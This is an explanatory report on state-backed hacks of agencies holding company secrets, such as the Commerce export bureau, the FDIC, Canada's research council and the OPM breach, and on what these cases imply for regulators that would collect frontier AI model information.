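# State-backed intrusions into government agencies that hold company secrets, and what they imply for regulators of frontier AI

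## What agencies hold, who attacks them and what an intrusion shows

A state-backed intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system by a government's own hackers or its contractors. Common targets include other governments' agencies, many of which hold confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial information that companies give them on the understanding that it stays private. Since 2006, hackers whom governments or security firms have linked to foreign states have broken into a series of such agencies in the United States and elsewhere.

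Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have proposed or adopted rules that would give regulators information about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Whether a regulator could keep that information from a foreign state depends mostly on government computer security, about which past intrusions provide twenty years of evidence.

### Why companies hand over secrets

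A civilian agency often cannot decide a case without facts that only the company has. A medicines regulator needs to know how a firm makes a drug before licensing it. Bank examiners read loan files, export-control officials need the specifications of the goods, and officials who oversee chemical plants want to know what a site stores and how its owner guards it.

A single filing for foreign-investment review can hold a lot of sensitive information about a company. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Treasury rules from 2020 list what a notice to the committee must contain. If a foreign investor wants to buy an American maker of specialised sensors, for example, the parties must estimate the firm's market share, name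 its direct competitors and list its contracts of the past three years with national-security agencies. They must also identify any product for which the government has no other supplier, describe the technology that falls under export controls, and attach the firm's cyber security plan if it has one. The buyer adds its plans for the business, such as closing a research site, and supplies its directors' passport numbers and dates of birth in a separate document.

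Companies upload all this through an online portal which, according to CFIUS, encrypts it automatically. Staff then circulate the notice to every member agency. Encryption helps if someone intercepts the file or copies it while it is encrypted, but much less if an intruder has logged in as an official who is allowed to read it. Circulating the notice increases the number of such officials.

### What legal confidentiality covers

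American law strictly protects these filings from disclosure, with some exceptions. The statute behind foreign-investment review forbids public disclosure of anything the parties file and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. CFIUS, which runs the reviews, will not even confirm that a filing exists. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) similarly keeps information from export licence applications confidential unless senior Commerce Department officials approve its release.

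Breaking the promise can be a crime. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or processes without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code punishes bank examiners who disclose borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans.

These rules bind insiders and limit what the public can obtain, so they do not apply to a foreign spy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, a page of guidance for prosecutors, lists what the government must prove under the Trade Secrets Act: the defendant was a federal officer or employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that agency policy or the law forbade its disclosure. An outside hacker does not meet the first requirement. An administrator who left a server unpatched would probably not meet the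 second, since he disclosed nothing himself. Other statutes make the break-in a crime, but the hacker is usually in a country that will not extradite him.

The gap matters to the agency as well as to the company. CFIUS says it keeps filings strictly confidential partly because it depends on voluntary filings, which companies make more readily when they trust that the contents will stay private. A company that doubts an agency's security can file late, write vaguely or, where filing is voluntary, not file at all.

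### Why the filings sit on unclassified networks

The rules mostly do not allow agencies to put company secrets on the separate networks that governments keep for classified information. The White House's Executive Order 13526 of 2009, *Classified National Security Information*, permits classification only if an authorised official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. The harm that the theft of an ordinary trade secret does to its owner is not enough to justify classification.

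Company filings therefore fall into a middle category called controlled unclassified information. The National Archives' *CUI Category* for proprietary business information covers trade secrets, product research and the designs of future products. Agencies must follow rules for handling these documents, but they keep them on the same unclassified network as their email and office files.

Classified systems have their own security rules. Hernandez (2026), in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*, reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 re-established a committee to set baseline requirements for these systems and issue binding directives to their operators. The director of the National Security Agency heads the committee. Few company filings get the protection given to classified systems. Extending it to all of them would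 be burdensome, because everyone who handled a filing would need a security clearance and access to a classified terminal.

The order leaves room for exceptions. Its categories include scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems on which national security depends. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does. Some information about frontier models could qualify on these grounds, and the government has already begun to classify some work on AI models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber capabilities.

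### Who attacks, and how an intrusion runs

Government ministries attract spies because they hold other governments' plans as well as companies' papers. In February 2026, the Straits Times article *Hackers hit sensitive targets like finance ministries in over 37 nations* described a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks had traced over the previous year. A "state-aligned" group had entered the networks of 70 organisations, including three finance ministries and five national law-enforcement and border agencies. The hackers read email and financial dealings, and their activity appeared to follow events such as trade negotiations and diplomatic visits. They got in with tailored fake emails and through known software flaws that the victims had not patched.

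Those are ordinary methods. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the Google-owned security firm's investigations in 2025, found that software flaws were the most common way in, at 32 per cent, followed by telephone calls that trick staff, at 11 per cent. Deceptive email accounted for 6 per cent. These figures cover criminals as well as spies, and espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups the firm observed. A state can also first break into a supplier whose software or service the target trusts, which is called a supply-chain compromise.

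Once inside, an intruder looks for credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that identify users to a network. With an administrator's credentials he can move from the first machine to the servers that hold what he wants, and his activity looks much like the administrator's. Mandiant found that the attackers who stayed longest, in some cases for more than a year, often preferred legitimate credentials to custom-made malicious software. They also operated from equipment at the edge of the network that ordinary security software does not monitor. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's network, may follow within hours or continue unnoticed for months.

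Intrusions tend to be detected late. The median dwell time, which is the time between an attacker's first access and its detection, was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days in espionage cases. CFIUS ordinarily has 45 days to review a transaction and another 45 to investigate it, so a spy who went unnoticed for 122 days could follow a case from start to finish. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of all investigations, and an outside party told them in 34 per cent. In the rest, the attackers announced themselves, which is common in extortion but doesn't help a spy.

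### What the theft of frontier model information would do

A regulator of frontier AI might come to hold anything from a model itself to the name of a compliance officer. The harm from theft varies too much across that range to treat "information about frontier models" as one category when judging the risk. The table ranks the main kinds of information from most to least harmful if stolen. The order is a judgement based largely on what the developer could still do after the theft.

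| Information | What a foreign state would gain | What the developer could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, outside the developer's control | Nothing that recalls the copy |
| Source code and training methods | A shortcut to training a comparable model, given enough chips and data | Little, except move on to newer methods |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Knowledge of which harmful tasks the model can do, and perhaps of how to make it do them | Strengthen the safeguards on models it still runs |
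| Descriptions of the developer's defences | Help in planning a second intrusion, into the developer | Change the defences, if it learns of the theft |
| Routine paperwork | Names, dates and corporate structure, useful for deceptive emails | Warn its staff |

Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, come first because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer and remove its safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, drew up a scale of security levels for weights in 2024, from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states).

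One could argue for ranking training methods above model weights. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, while a good method may carry over to the thief's next several models, and a description of it can fit into a short document that nobody would notice being taken. However, the thief still needs computing power to use the method, while a copied model works immediately. The first two rows are closer to each other than either is to the rest.

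Test results vary in how useful they would be to a thief. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A finding like that gives a thief little, and developers often publish such findings themselves. The detailed test records are more sensitive because they may contain the questions that drew out dangerous answers, or the answers themselves. Incident reports belong at this level if they explain how someone got past a safeguard, and with the paperwork if they only say that something happened.

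Descriptions of a company's defences rank fourth because they do no harm until someone uses them to break into the company. If that second break-in succeeds, though, the thief may steal the model weights, which would be a much worse loss than the theft from the regulator. Agencies already collect such descriptions. A CFIUS notice, for example, includes a cyber security plan.

### Reading the cases as evidence

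A list of known intrusions is a poor sample of what happens to government networks. It omits intrusions that nobody noticed and most of the attempts that failed, which agencies seldom report and may not know about. The first omission makes agencies look better than they are, the second makes them look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The cases therefore show that intrusions of a given kind can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often. Even the 122-day median for espionage covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

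The strength of an attribution, a claim about who carried out an intrusion, depends on who makes it and how firmly. The strongest come from governments that name a foreign service and charge individual officers, and the weakest from unnamed officials who tell a newspaper whom they suspect. Palo Alto Networks described the attackers it investigated as state-aligned but declined to name a country, though The Straits Times pointed out that some of their actions coincided with events of particular interest to China. The company also listed Brazil's mines and energy ministry among the victims, but an official there said the ministry had not identified an attack. Saying that China hacked Brazil would therefore be a much stronger claim than anyone in the article made.

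Reports of intrusions also use "accessed" and "taken" to mean different things. An intruder has "accessed" a file if he opened it or could have. "Taken" means that a copy left the network, and proving that requires records which victims frequently lack. Mandiant reports that users of BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of spying software, stayed undetected for 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. By the time of discovery, the logs from the first 300 days or so are gone, and some attackers wipe the rest. When the Treasury disclosed the intrusion of 2024, it said that the attacker had accessed unclassified documents, which leaves open whether any were taken. Similarly, an agency that reports "no evidence" of exfiltration may have searched good records and found nothing, or may have had no records to search. Victims without records often have to assume the worst,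 so a large reported loss may exceed the real one.

Some of the best-documented cases involve people's records rather than companies' secrets. In the most famous, the Office of Personnel Management breach, intruders took the files of federal employees and of applicants for security clearances. A spy service wants such files in order to recruit agents and expose other countries' agents, so the theft is no direct evidence of its interest in trade secrets, though it is evidence about the agency's defenses. An agency whose staff missed an intruder in one database for months would probably have missed the same intruder in another on the same network, unless it guarded that one differently. The strength of this inference depends on the agency. It is strong for CFIUS, because directors' passport numbers and details of the target firm's technology arrive in the same submission.

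## Early intrusions into agencies with company secrets, 2006–2014

Between 2006 and 2014, intruders got into three agencies whose files included company secrets: an American export-licensing bureau, the federal insurer of American bank deposits and Canada's national research council. In all three cases, much more is publicly known about which machines the intruders reached than about what they copied.

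### The Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Applicants have to explain what they want to sell. In *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that makers of encryption hardware had to give the bureau detailed design information to get a licence. In 2024 the bureau proposed to collect reports from developers of frontier models.

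On the morning of 13 July 2006, the bureau's deputy under secretary could not log in to his computer. David Jarrell, a Commerce security manager, later told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2007) that another bureau computer had tried and failed three times to get into the official's account, and the system had automatically locked the account. The same computer had tried to reach two outside internet addresses after hours, when its user was out of the office. Staff found in the previous night's logs that two more computers had been contacting one of those addresses, and they disconnected all three computers. By 18 August they had found 33 infected computers, all but one of them the bureau's.

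If the intruders had stopped after two attempts, the account would not have locked. Nothing in Jarrell's timeline suggests the department was about to find them another way.

The attackers had used a rootkit, software that hides an intruder and gives him privileged access to the machine. Representative Jim Langevin described it when he opened the April 2007 hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Insecurity* (2009). Sipress (2006) reported in The Washington Post that the bureau had to replace hundreds of workstations, many times the 33 that Jarrell counted as infected. The rootkit probably explains the difference, because it is hard to prove that a computer has no rootkit, and an agency that can afford to will replace any machine it doubts.

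Replacing the workstations left open the route the attackers had used, so the bureau also cut its internet access. CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department* quoted emails in which Mark Foulon, the acting under secretary, explained why. In August he wrote that attackers had got into unattended workstations overnight. By September, after trying smaller steps, he had concluded that "Internet access in itself is a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate". According to *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers*, from 1 September employees could go online only at separate computers not connected to the bureau's network.

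The hearing showed how little the department knew about the intruders. Its staff had gone through eight months of firewall logs without finding the first infection, so nobody could say how long the intruders had been inside. Jarrell also conceded that he could not be certain he had removed everything. He said that the bureau had no evidence of lost data. Langevin objected to the word "lost", because a spy copies a file and leaves the original in place.

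The intruders reached 33 computers, which belonged to two of Commerce's 330 systems. Jarrell did not say whether either system held export-licence applications. It is not known whether the intruders took anything, but they seem to have meant to, because one computer appeared to be preparing files to be sent out when staff isolated it.

The State Department could be more definite about an intrusion into its own network that summer. Donald Reid, a State security official, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that an employee in the East Asia and Pacific region had opened an infected Word document in late May. Monitoring software detected the outgoing connection immediately. Staff watched the intruders, saw a limited amount of data leave and cut the whole region off from the internet for about three weeks. State admitted a loss and Commerce did not, but Commerce had a much poorer view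 of its own network, so its finding of "no evidence" is a weaker sign that nothing was taken.

The attribution to China is weak. The Register's *Chinese crackers attack* (2006) cited unnamed consultants and officials who suspected at least tacit support from the Chinese government. At the hearing, Jarrell said Commerce could not determine the source. Reid added that hackers cover their trail, so an attack traced to a server in China is not necessarily the work of the Chinese state. The target fits a Chinese interest, since the bureau controls exports to China, but the same exports would interest other countries too.

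### The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2010–2013

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and examines the banks. It also receives resolution plans, in which large banks explain how they could be wound up if they failed. The FDIC Office of Inspector General called parts of these plans "highly sensitive" after a departing employee took some without permission, in a case unrelated to foreign hackers.

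The hacking of the FDIC became public only in 2016. That July, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Interim Staff Report* (2016) described a May 2013 memo from the agency's inspector general, Jon Rymer, to its chairman, Martin Gruenberg. In October 2010, the FDIC's security staff had learned that an intruder controlled an employee's desktop computer. The same intruder got into more of the agency's computers in 2011 and again in April 2013. In all, the intruder compromised 12 workstations and 10 servers.

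The twelve compromised FDIC workstations included those of the former chairman, her chief of staff and the general counsel. Gordon (2016), in *Chinese government suspected of hacking into FDIC computers*, identified the chairman as Sheila Bair. At a 2016 hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology heard that the intruder appeared to have had access to senior officials' machines for at least a year before the FDIC acted. As head of a bank regulator in the years after the financial crisis, the chairman probably had correspondence about troubled banks on her computer.

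That is an inference about what the intruder could have read. The committee staff's account of the hacking lists machines but not files, so it doesn't show whether bank secrets were taken.

The congressional staff wrote that the intruder "is believed to have been the Chinese government". CBS News' *China probably hacked the FDIC for three years* traced that belief to an internal FDIC investigation. This attribution is firmer than the anonymous suspicions about the Commerce intrusion, but it is still an agency's internal view relayed by the staff, which is much weaker than one government officially accusing another.

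The report's most striking claim was that the FDIC had hidden the hacking. One witness told the staff that a senior technology official had ordered employees not to discuss it because the news might endanger Gruenberg's Senate confirmation as chairman. The staff cited no other source for this motive, and they worked for the committee's Republican majority, which was in a bitter dispute with the agency over other data breaches. The agency's failure to report the hacking is better supported. In 2013, Rymer criticised the agency for breaking its own policies and not alerting the appropriate authorities. He also notified congressional committees, so some members of Congress could have known about the intrusion three years before the public did.

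The staff finished their report two days before Gruenberg was due to testify, so it does not include his answer to the charge. The agency's other replies concerned the later breaches, in which departing employees took data with them. The agency accepted all eleven of the inspector general's recommendations about those breaches. Its chief information officer, Lawrence Gross, denied knowing of any instruction to limit the documents sent to Congress, but an employee had described one in an interview with the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

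### Canada's National Research Council, 2014

The National Research Council is the Canadian government's research and development arm. *Canada says China hacked its science agency computers* (2014) reports that the council works with thousands of Canadian firms a year to bring new technologies to market. A spy inside its network might therefore find the unreleased work of many companies at once.

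On 29 July 2014 the Canadian government announced an intrusion there. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2014) said that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had detected "a highly sophisticated Chinese state-sponsored actor". Radio Canada International (2014) noted that Canada had never openly blamed China before. The Chinese embassy rejected the allegation as groundless, and Canada's foreign minister, who was in China at the time, had to raise the matter with his counterpart. The announcement contained no technical evidence. Even so, it is by far the strongest attribution of the three, because a government made it publicly, based on its own intelligence service's findings, and accepted the diplomatic quarrel that followed.

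Officials completely isolated the council's network, which was already separate from the main government network. The council's president told staff not to connect phones, tablets or memory sticks. The council told its clients and the privacy commissioner about the breach. Canadian Manufacturing's *Chinese hacked into NRC computers* reported that the council would release nothing further, citing security and confidentiality. IT World Canada quoted the council's estimate that building a new, secure system would take about a year.

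The late warning mattered more to the clients than the apology did. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2014), in *Chinese cyberattack infiltrated system holding personal data*, relayed a report that the privacy commissioner's office first heard of a breach on 23 July. According to a later news report, summarised in *Ca: Cyberattack at NRC occurred weeks before alert sent out* (Dissent, 2015), the government knew much earlier. Officials waited at least three weeks after learning that a hacker had stolen secret information before they warned anyone outside, and the warning came a day after the story broke in the media. Secrecy can help investigators watch an intruder without alerting him, but a firm that heard three weeks sooner could have changed its passwords or brought forward a patent application.

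The intruder certainly reached a system that held personal information. VentureBeat reported that the council's president, John McDougall, warned staff that "any information held in our systems" might have been compromised, which was a worst-case assumption. The government said it had no evidence of compromised data on the main government network, but that assurance did not cover the council's network.

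The best evidence of what the intruder took is the 2015 report of stolen secrets, which did not specify whose secrets they were. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese state-affiliated hackers attack Canada National Research Council* says the hackers used emails with malicious links, and cites the Canadian Cyber Incident Response Centre's view that they wanted intellectual property and trade secrets. It is therefore reasonable to believe that company secrets were the target, though no named firm's secrets are known to have been taken.

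The Alliance also says that the intrusion cost Canada hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure comes from a government slide obtained by The Globe and Mail. ITBusiness.ca noted that it was an estimate of what a total compromise across several departments could cost, so it is not the cost of rebuilding the council's network. The rebuilding took far longer than the promised year to make the network secure. *Internal briefing says Canada's National Research Council remains exposed* (Malone, 2026) described a troubled reconstruction after two major attacks and a briefing that still warned of high-risk attacks.

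### A wall around each agency

In these years, agencies mostly responded by each strengthening its own perimeter, the boundary between its network and the internet. Commerce added active blocking and closer traffic inspection to its firewalls and bought more storage for their logs. It also split the bureau's network so that computers used for export licensing could not reach the internet. The department budgeted $120 million for computer security in 2008.

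American law encouraged this approach, because the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made the head of each agency responsible for its security. At the 2007 hearing, Representative Michael McCaul asked whether the Department of Homeland Security should take charge for the whole government. Greg Wilshusen of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, thought the department would struggle to compel other departments and should fix its own systems first. Jerry Dixon, who led the department's cyber security division, did not want the department to take charge either. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that an agency's own information chief knew its business better than any outsider could.

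There was a good case for starting with basic security, since auditors had found significant weaknesses at 21 of the 24 largest agencies, and some still used vendors' well-known default passwords. State and Commerce had both just received an F for compliance with the 2002 law. But when Langevin asked whether an A-plus would have stopped the attacks, Reid said no. Jarrell had written much the same in his testimony, because the attackers had exploited flaws that had no patch. Wilshusen explained that the grades measured whether agencies carried out security tasks, not whether the tasks worked.

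The witnesses wanted faster detection as well as stronger perimeter defences, and the government had begun to provide some detection centrally. A Homeland Security programme called Einstein collected data on suspicious traffic across agencies. Officials said that gathering and sharing such data took four or five hours with Einstein, down from five to seven days. In 2007 the programme covered nine agencies, and Commerce was still exploring whether to join. Neither Einstein nor a better firewall dealt with the risk from software that an agency had bought and trusted, and intruders used such software to get into Commerce again in 2020.

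In July 2014, the research council was still outside the government's common network, and the government's first precaution was to keep it off that network. Canada later changed its approach. In a *Special Report* on cyber defence, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians credited the government with a robust "horizontal" defence that covers departments together.

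## The Office of Personnel Management breach, 2012–2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. In 2014 it also handled the background checks for most federal agencies, so it held detailed questionnaires about the private lives of millions of people. Hackers were already copying those questionnaires from OPM's network when Canada announced the intrusion into its research council in July 2014, and they went undetected for another nine months.

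Congress spent a year investigating the breach, and its staff interviewed the engineers who had fought the intruders. As a result, readers can follow much of this case day by day, which they cannot do for the earlier cases.

### Two intruders at once

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* dates the earliest known access to July 2012. Investigators learned of it only in 2015, from malware they found that year. They never fully established how or when the hackers first got in, largely because OPM had kept poor records of its network traffic.

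By the end of 2013 two intruders were active. The committee's staff called them Hacker X1 and Hacker X2, though each was probably a team. X1 left traces from November 2013 and X2 from December.

On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that helps agencies respond to intrusions, warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM had not noticed this itself, and accounts differ on how it was discovered. The committee's timeline credits an unnamed third party, while *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) credits Einstein, the monitoring programme that Commerce was still considering joining in 2007. The data was leaving between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m.

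OPM chose to watch X1 before acting, and did so for about two months with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency. An agency that expels an intruder too early may miss other ways he can get back in, but waiting too long lets him take more.

During that time X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background checks. Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, told a House Oversight Committee hearing, published as *OPM Data Breach* (2015), that they were outdated security documents and manuals about OPM's servers. She agreed that a reader could learn from them how the system was built. Someone who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents might also contain account names, machine names and network addresses. Such information helps with a second intrusion, but OPM did not treat its loss as serious. When the press reported the March discovery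 that July, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told a television station that no information had been lost. She later explained that she had meant personal information.

Meanwhile, X2 logged in on 7 May with the credentials of an employee at KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that did fieldwork for background checks. X2 then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way into the network that does not depend on the original login.

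Later in May, OPM saw X1 install keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations. With the administrators' passwords, X1 could probably have opened the databases. Jeff Wagner, OPM's head of security operations, told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone." On 27 May the agency carried out a plan it called the "Big Bang". Staff reset the administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose old ones X1 had compromised, and took infected systems offline. The next day the response team concluded that the intruder had gone.

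The operation removed X1, as far as anyone knows. But the defenders had designed it around the accounts and machines they had seen X1 use, and they didn't know about the KeyPoint login, so X2 remained in the network.

In June, X2 connected to the servers that supported background investigations and reached OPM's mainframe. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), based on an official timeline the trade magazine obtained, dates the first copying of background files to 3 July. The copying continued into August. In October the hackers moved into an Interior Department data centre where OPM stored its personnel records, and on 15 December they copied those records. They appear to have copied the fingerprints around 26 March 2015.

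The committee's Republican majority thought X1 and X2 were connected and "possibly coordinated". The two had the same target, similar methods and similar timing. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, also argued that the stolen manuals had helped the hackers come back. His claim is plausible, but it is an inference from the order of events.

### How OPM found the second intruder

Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer on OPM's security team, detected X2 in mid-April 2015. The previous December, OPM had installed a tool that could decrypt traffic leaving the network, and the team noticed an unfamiliar certificate on some of it. That traffic was going to opmsecurity.org, a site registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. The program sending it was disguised as McAfee antivirus software, which Saulsbury pointed out OPM did not use.

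OPM then ran a detection tool from the security company Cylance across the network. Cylance's chief executive told Dark Reading (2016) that his staff had found more than 2,000 pieces of malicious software. US-CERT entered the details from OPM into Einstein, which detected the intrusion at the Interior Department two days later. Einstein could not have detected it earlier because it relied on signatures of malicious software that someone had already identified.

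The software vendor CyTech later claimed to have discovered the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, rejected this claim in a 2016 letter. US-CERT's records showed that OPM had reported the suspicious activity five or six days before the demonstration. OPM therefore deserves credit for finding X2 itself, but by then X2 had been active for about sixteen months. If X2 also planted the malicious software of July 2012, which nobody has established, the dwell time was 33 months.

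### What the hackers took

The hackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They also took background-check data on 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for a check and the other 1.8 million were spouses or members of applicants' households. Some people were probably in both groups. OPM first estimated that the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, but later raised the figure to 5.6 million.

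The evidence that data left the network is much better here than in the cases from 2006 to 2014. US-CERT, for example, found signs of the December transfer in stored records of network traffic. But Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quoted the majority staff's conclusion that, because of poor logging, the country would never know with complete certainty which documents the attackers took.

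OPM made the loss larger by keeping so many old files on its network. Some concerned people who had applied for federal jobs in the 1980s and never got them. At the hearing, Chaffetz asked why the questionnaires of people OPM was not currently investigating had to be on the network. If OPM had kept the old files offline, X2 would have got only the recent ones. Any regulator that keeps company filings online after deciding the case would likewise lose more in a breach.

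### The missing controls

**Two-factor login** requires a second proof of identity, such as a card, in addition to a password, so a stolen password is not enough. A White House policy had called for it several years before the breach, as GCN (2016) noted, but OPM required only one per cent of its users to log in with a card. The committee's majority concluded that two-factor login would have kept the intruder out.

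Andy Ozment of Homeland Security testified, according to IAPP, that two-factor login had prevented further unauthorised access from January 2015, but the committee's timeline puts the theft of the fingerprints in late March. If both dates are right, the backdoor or some other malicious software was probably still sending out data after X2 could no longer log in. Two-factor login would very likely have stopped X2 from using the KeyPoint password on 7 May 2014, but it was much less effective once X2 had been inside for months.

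**Network separation.** X2 came in as a contractor's employee and got to the mainframe, and from there to another department's data centre. A KeyPoint investigator did not need access to most of this. Separating OPM's systems would have slowed X2 down and given OPM more chances to notice the intrusion, although it would have helped less once X2 had obtained more powerful accounts. The majority recommended "zero trust", which means trusting users inside a network no more than users outside it. The White House returned to that idea after the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

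When Chaffetz presented the report in 2016, he complained that OPM's old systems could not support encryption. Archuleta had testified in 2015 that encryption would not have prevented this theft, because the hackers had stolen privileged accounts and could decrypt the data. She was probably right. The encrypted portal for foreign-investment filings has the same limit.

An agency can't patch or monitor a server it doesn't know it has. OPM's inspector general, Patrick McFarland, reported in 2014 that the agency lacked a complete list of its servers, databases and devices. Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, told the House Oversight Committee in June 2015 that the list was now complete, though it changed daily, but the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, did not believe her.

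The inspector general's office had been warning of weaknesses at OPM since 2005. Its 2014 audit found that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid authorisation, the formal decision that a system is secure enough to operate. The office recommended that Archuleta consider shutting those systems down. She refused because retirees would not have been paid and the agency could not have issued new clearances. By June 2015 all but one of the 11 had an extension or a limited authorisation, though extending an authorisation does not make a system more secure.

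Archuleta's refusal is understandable, and most agencies would have done the same. An inspector general can recommend closing an insecure system, but the director has to answer to the people who depend on it. A regulator that needed its filing system to meet legal deadlines would face similar pressure to keep it running.

OPM also spent very little on security. The appendix to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) lists cyber security spending at 24 agencies and groups of programmes. OPM spent $7 million in fiscal year 2015, the least of any on the list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent $25 million, Commerce $194 million and the Treasury $271 million. These figures are not adjusted for agency size, so they are only a rough guide to how well each agency protected itself.

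### Was the breach preventable?

The Republican majority's first key finding was that the breach "was preventable". The body of their report, as quoted by the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), makes the more careful claim that basic controls and faster use of modern tools could have delayed, "potentially prevented" or reduced the theft.

The House Oversight Committee's Democrats refused to endorse the report. Their *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) made two main objections. The first was that the majority had neglected the contractors. The hackers had used a contractor's credentials, and the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate. The second was that nobody else had done better at detection. No intelligence agency had spotted the attackers, and OPM had caught them with tools deployed by Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz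 had demanded at least five times.

The Democrats had good reason to look at contractors. USIS, another company that carried out background checks for OPM, detected a breach in June 2014. Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015) dates the start of that breach to December 2013, the same month as the first traces of X2 at OPM. In September 2014 US-CERT found sophisticated malicious software on two KeyPoint computers. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, denied that his company was to blame for the OPM breach and said the employee whose credentials the hackers used had been working on an OPM system. The official timeline lists the method of theft as "unknown", so it is unclear whether KeyPoint or OPM lost the password. In either case, OPM had chosen to accept a password alone as proof of identity.

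The Democrats' point about detection is weaker because it is true of X2 but not of X1, whom outsiders detected first. The outsiders' warning in March 2014 should have led OPM to look harder for other intruders.

OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, said that the agency disagreed with much of the report, which "does not fully reflect where this agency stands today". Her statement defended OPM as it was in 2016, after a year of repairs, and did not address the criticism of OPM as it was in 2014.

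The majority was right that OPM could have stopped the login of 7 May 2014 with two-factor authentication, which it was already supposed to have. Stopping that login would probably not have ended the campaign. The hackers had been attacking OPM and its contractors for months, they had the manuals, and they would probably have tried another way in. But the delay might have given OPM enough time to detect them, which could have saved many of the files.

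Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the director of US-CERT, gave the most important testimony for other agencies. She said the state of OPM's networks in May 2014 was "not unlike other similarly situated agencies". If so, OPM was unlucky as well as careless, and the same hackers could have done similar damage elsewhere. She had some reason to be lenient, since her team depended on agencies' voluntary cooperation and she told the committee she worried about frightening them off. OPM was also worse than most agencies on at least two measures, its use of two-factor login and its budget. But her team had seen inside many agencies' networks, and her view fits what auditors had found at the largest agencies by 2007.

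### Who did it

The majority's report concluded that a group called Axiom was likely responsible for the X1 intrusion and one called Deep Panda for the X2 intrusion. According to Federal News Network, the report based these attributions on the malware investigators found and on similarities to earlier attacks that others had publicly linked to the same groups. Security companies had tied both groups to China.

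This argument links the software to the group, and then the group to the Chinese state. Either link could be wrong, because hackers can share or copy tools. The committee did not make the second link. When Chaffetz presented the report, he said, "We believe it happened from overseas," but declined to name a country.

The executive branch was also cautious. The official timeline of July 2015 does not identify a culprit, though FCW wrote that all official signs pointed to China as a leading suspect. More than a year later, Tucker still said only that the United States suspected Chinese espionage. Most experts believed that China was responsible, and they were probably right. But as a formal attribution, the executive branch's position was weaker than Canada's public accusation over a much smaller intrusion in 2014.

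### What changed afterwards

Archuleta lost her job over the breach. In June 2016, OPM told the committee that it had extended two-factor login to all users. Chaffetz had earlier criticised the agency because only one per cent of users had it. OPM said it had also restricted remote access to government-owned computers, begun to monitor all its systems continuously, and installed software that stops sensitive data such as social security numbers from leaving the network without authorisation. These are the agency's own claims, but they suggest that OPM lacked these protections before the breach mainly because it had not made them a priority, rather than because the technology was unavailable.

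The more radical reform changed who looked after the files. The government set up a National Background Investigations Bureau to take over the checks, and the committee's report described it as administered by the Defense Department. That department spent $9.1 billion on cyber security in 2015, about 1,300 times as much as OPM. Most of that money was not for protecting personnel files, but the department clearly had more expertise than OPM.

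The move led the committee to ask what would become of the new computing environment that OPM had been building partly for the background checks. McFarland had already warned that OPM did not know the project's true cost. Its $93 million estimate left out moving nearly 50 major systems to the new environment, which he expected to be the most expensive part. A government that wants its best-defended department to store sensitive information would do better to decide that before another agency collects it.

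### Personal files and the recruitment of insiders

Although the hackers took personal files rather than trade secrets, the breach shows that a civilian agency could lose files it knew were sensitive, even after years of warnings. The files also matter because they can help a spy service find and recruit insiders.

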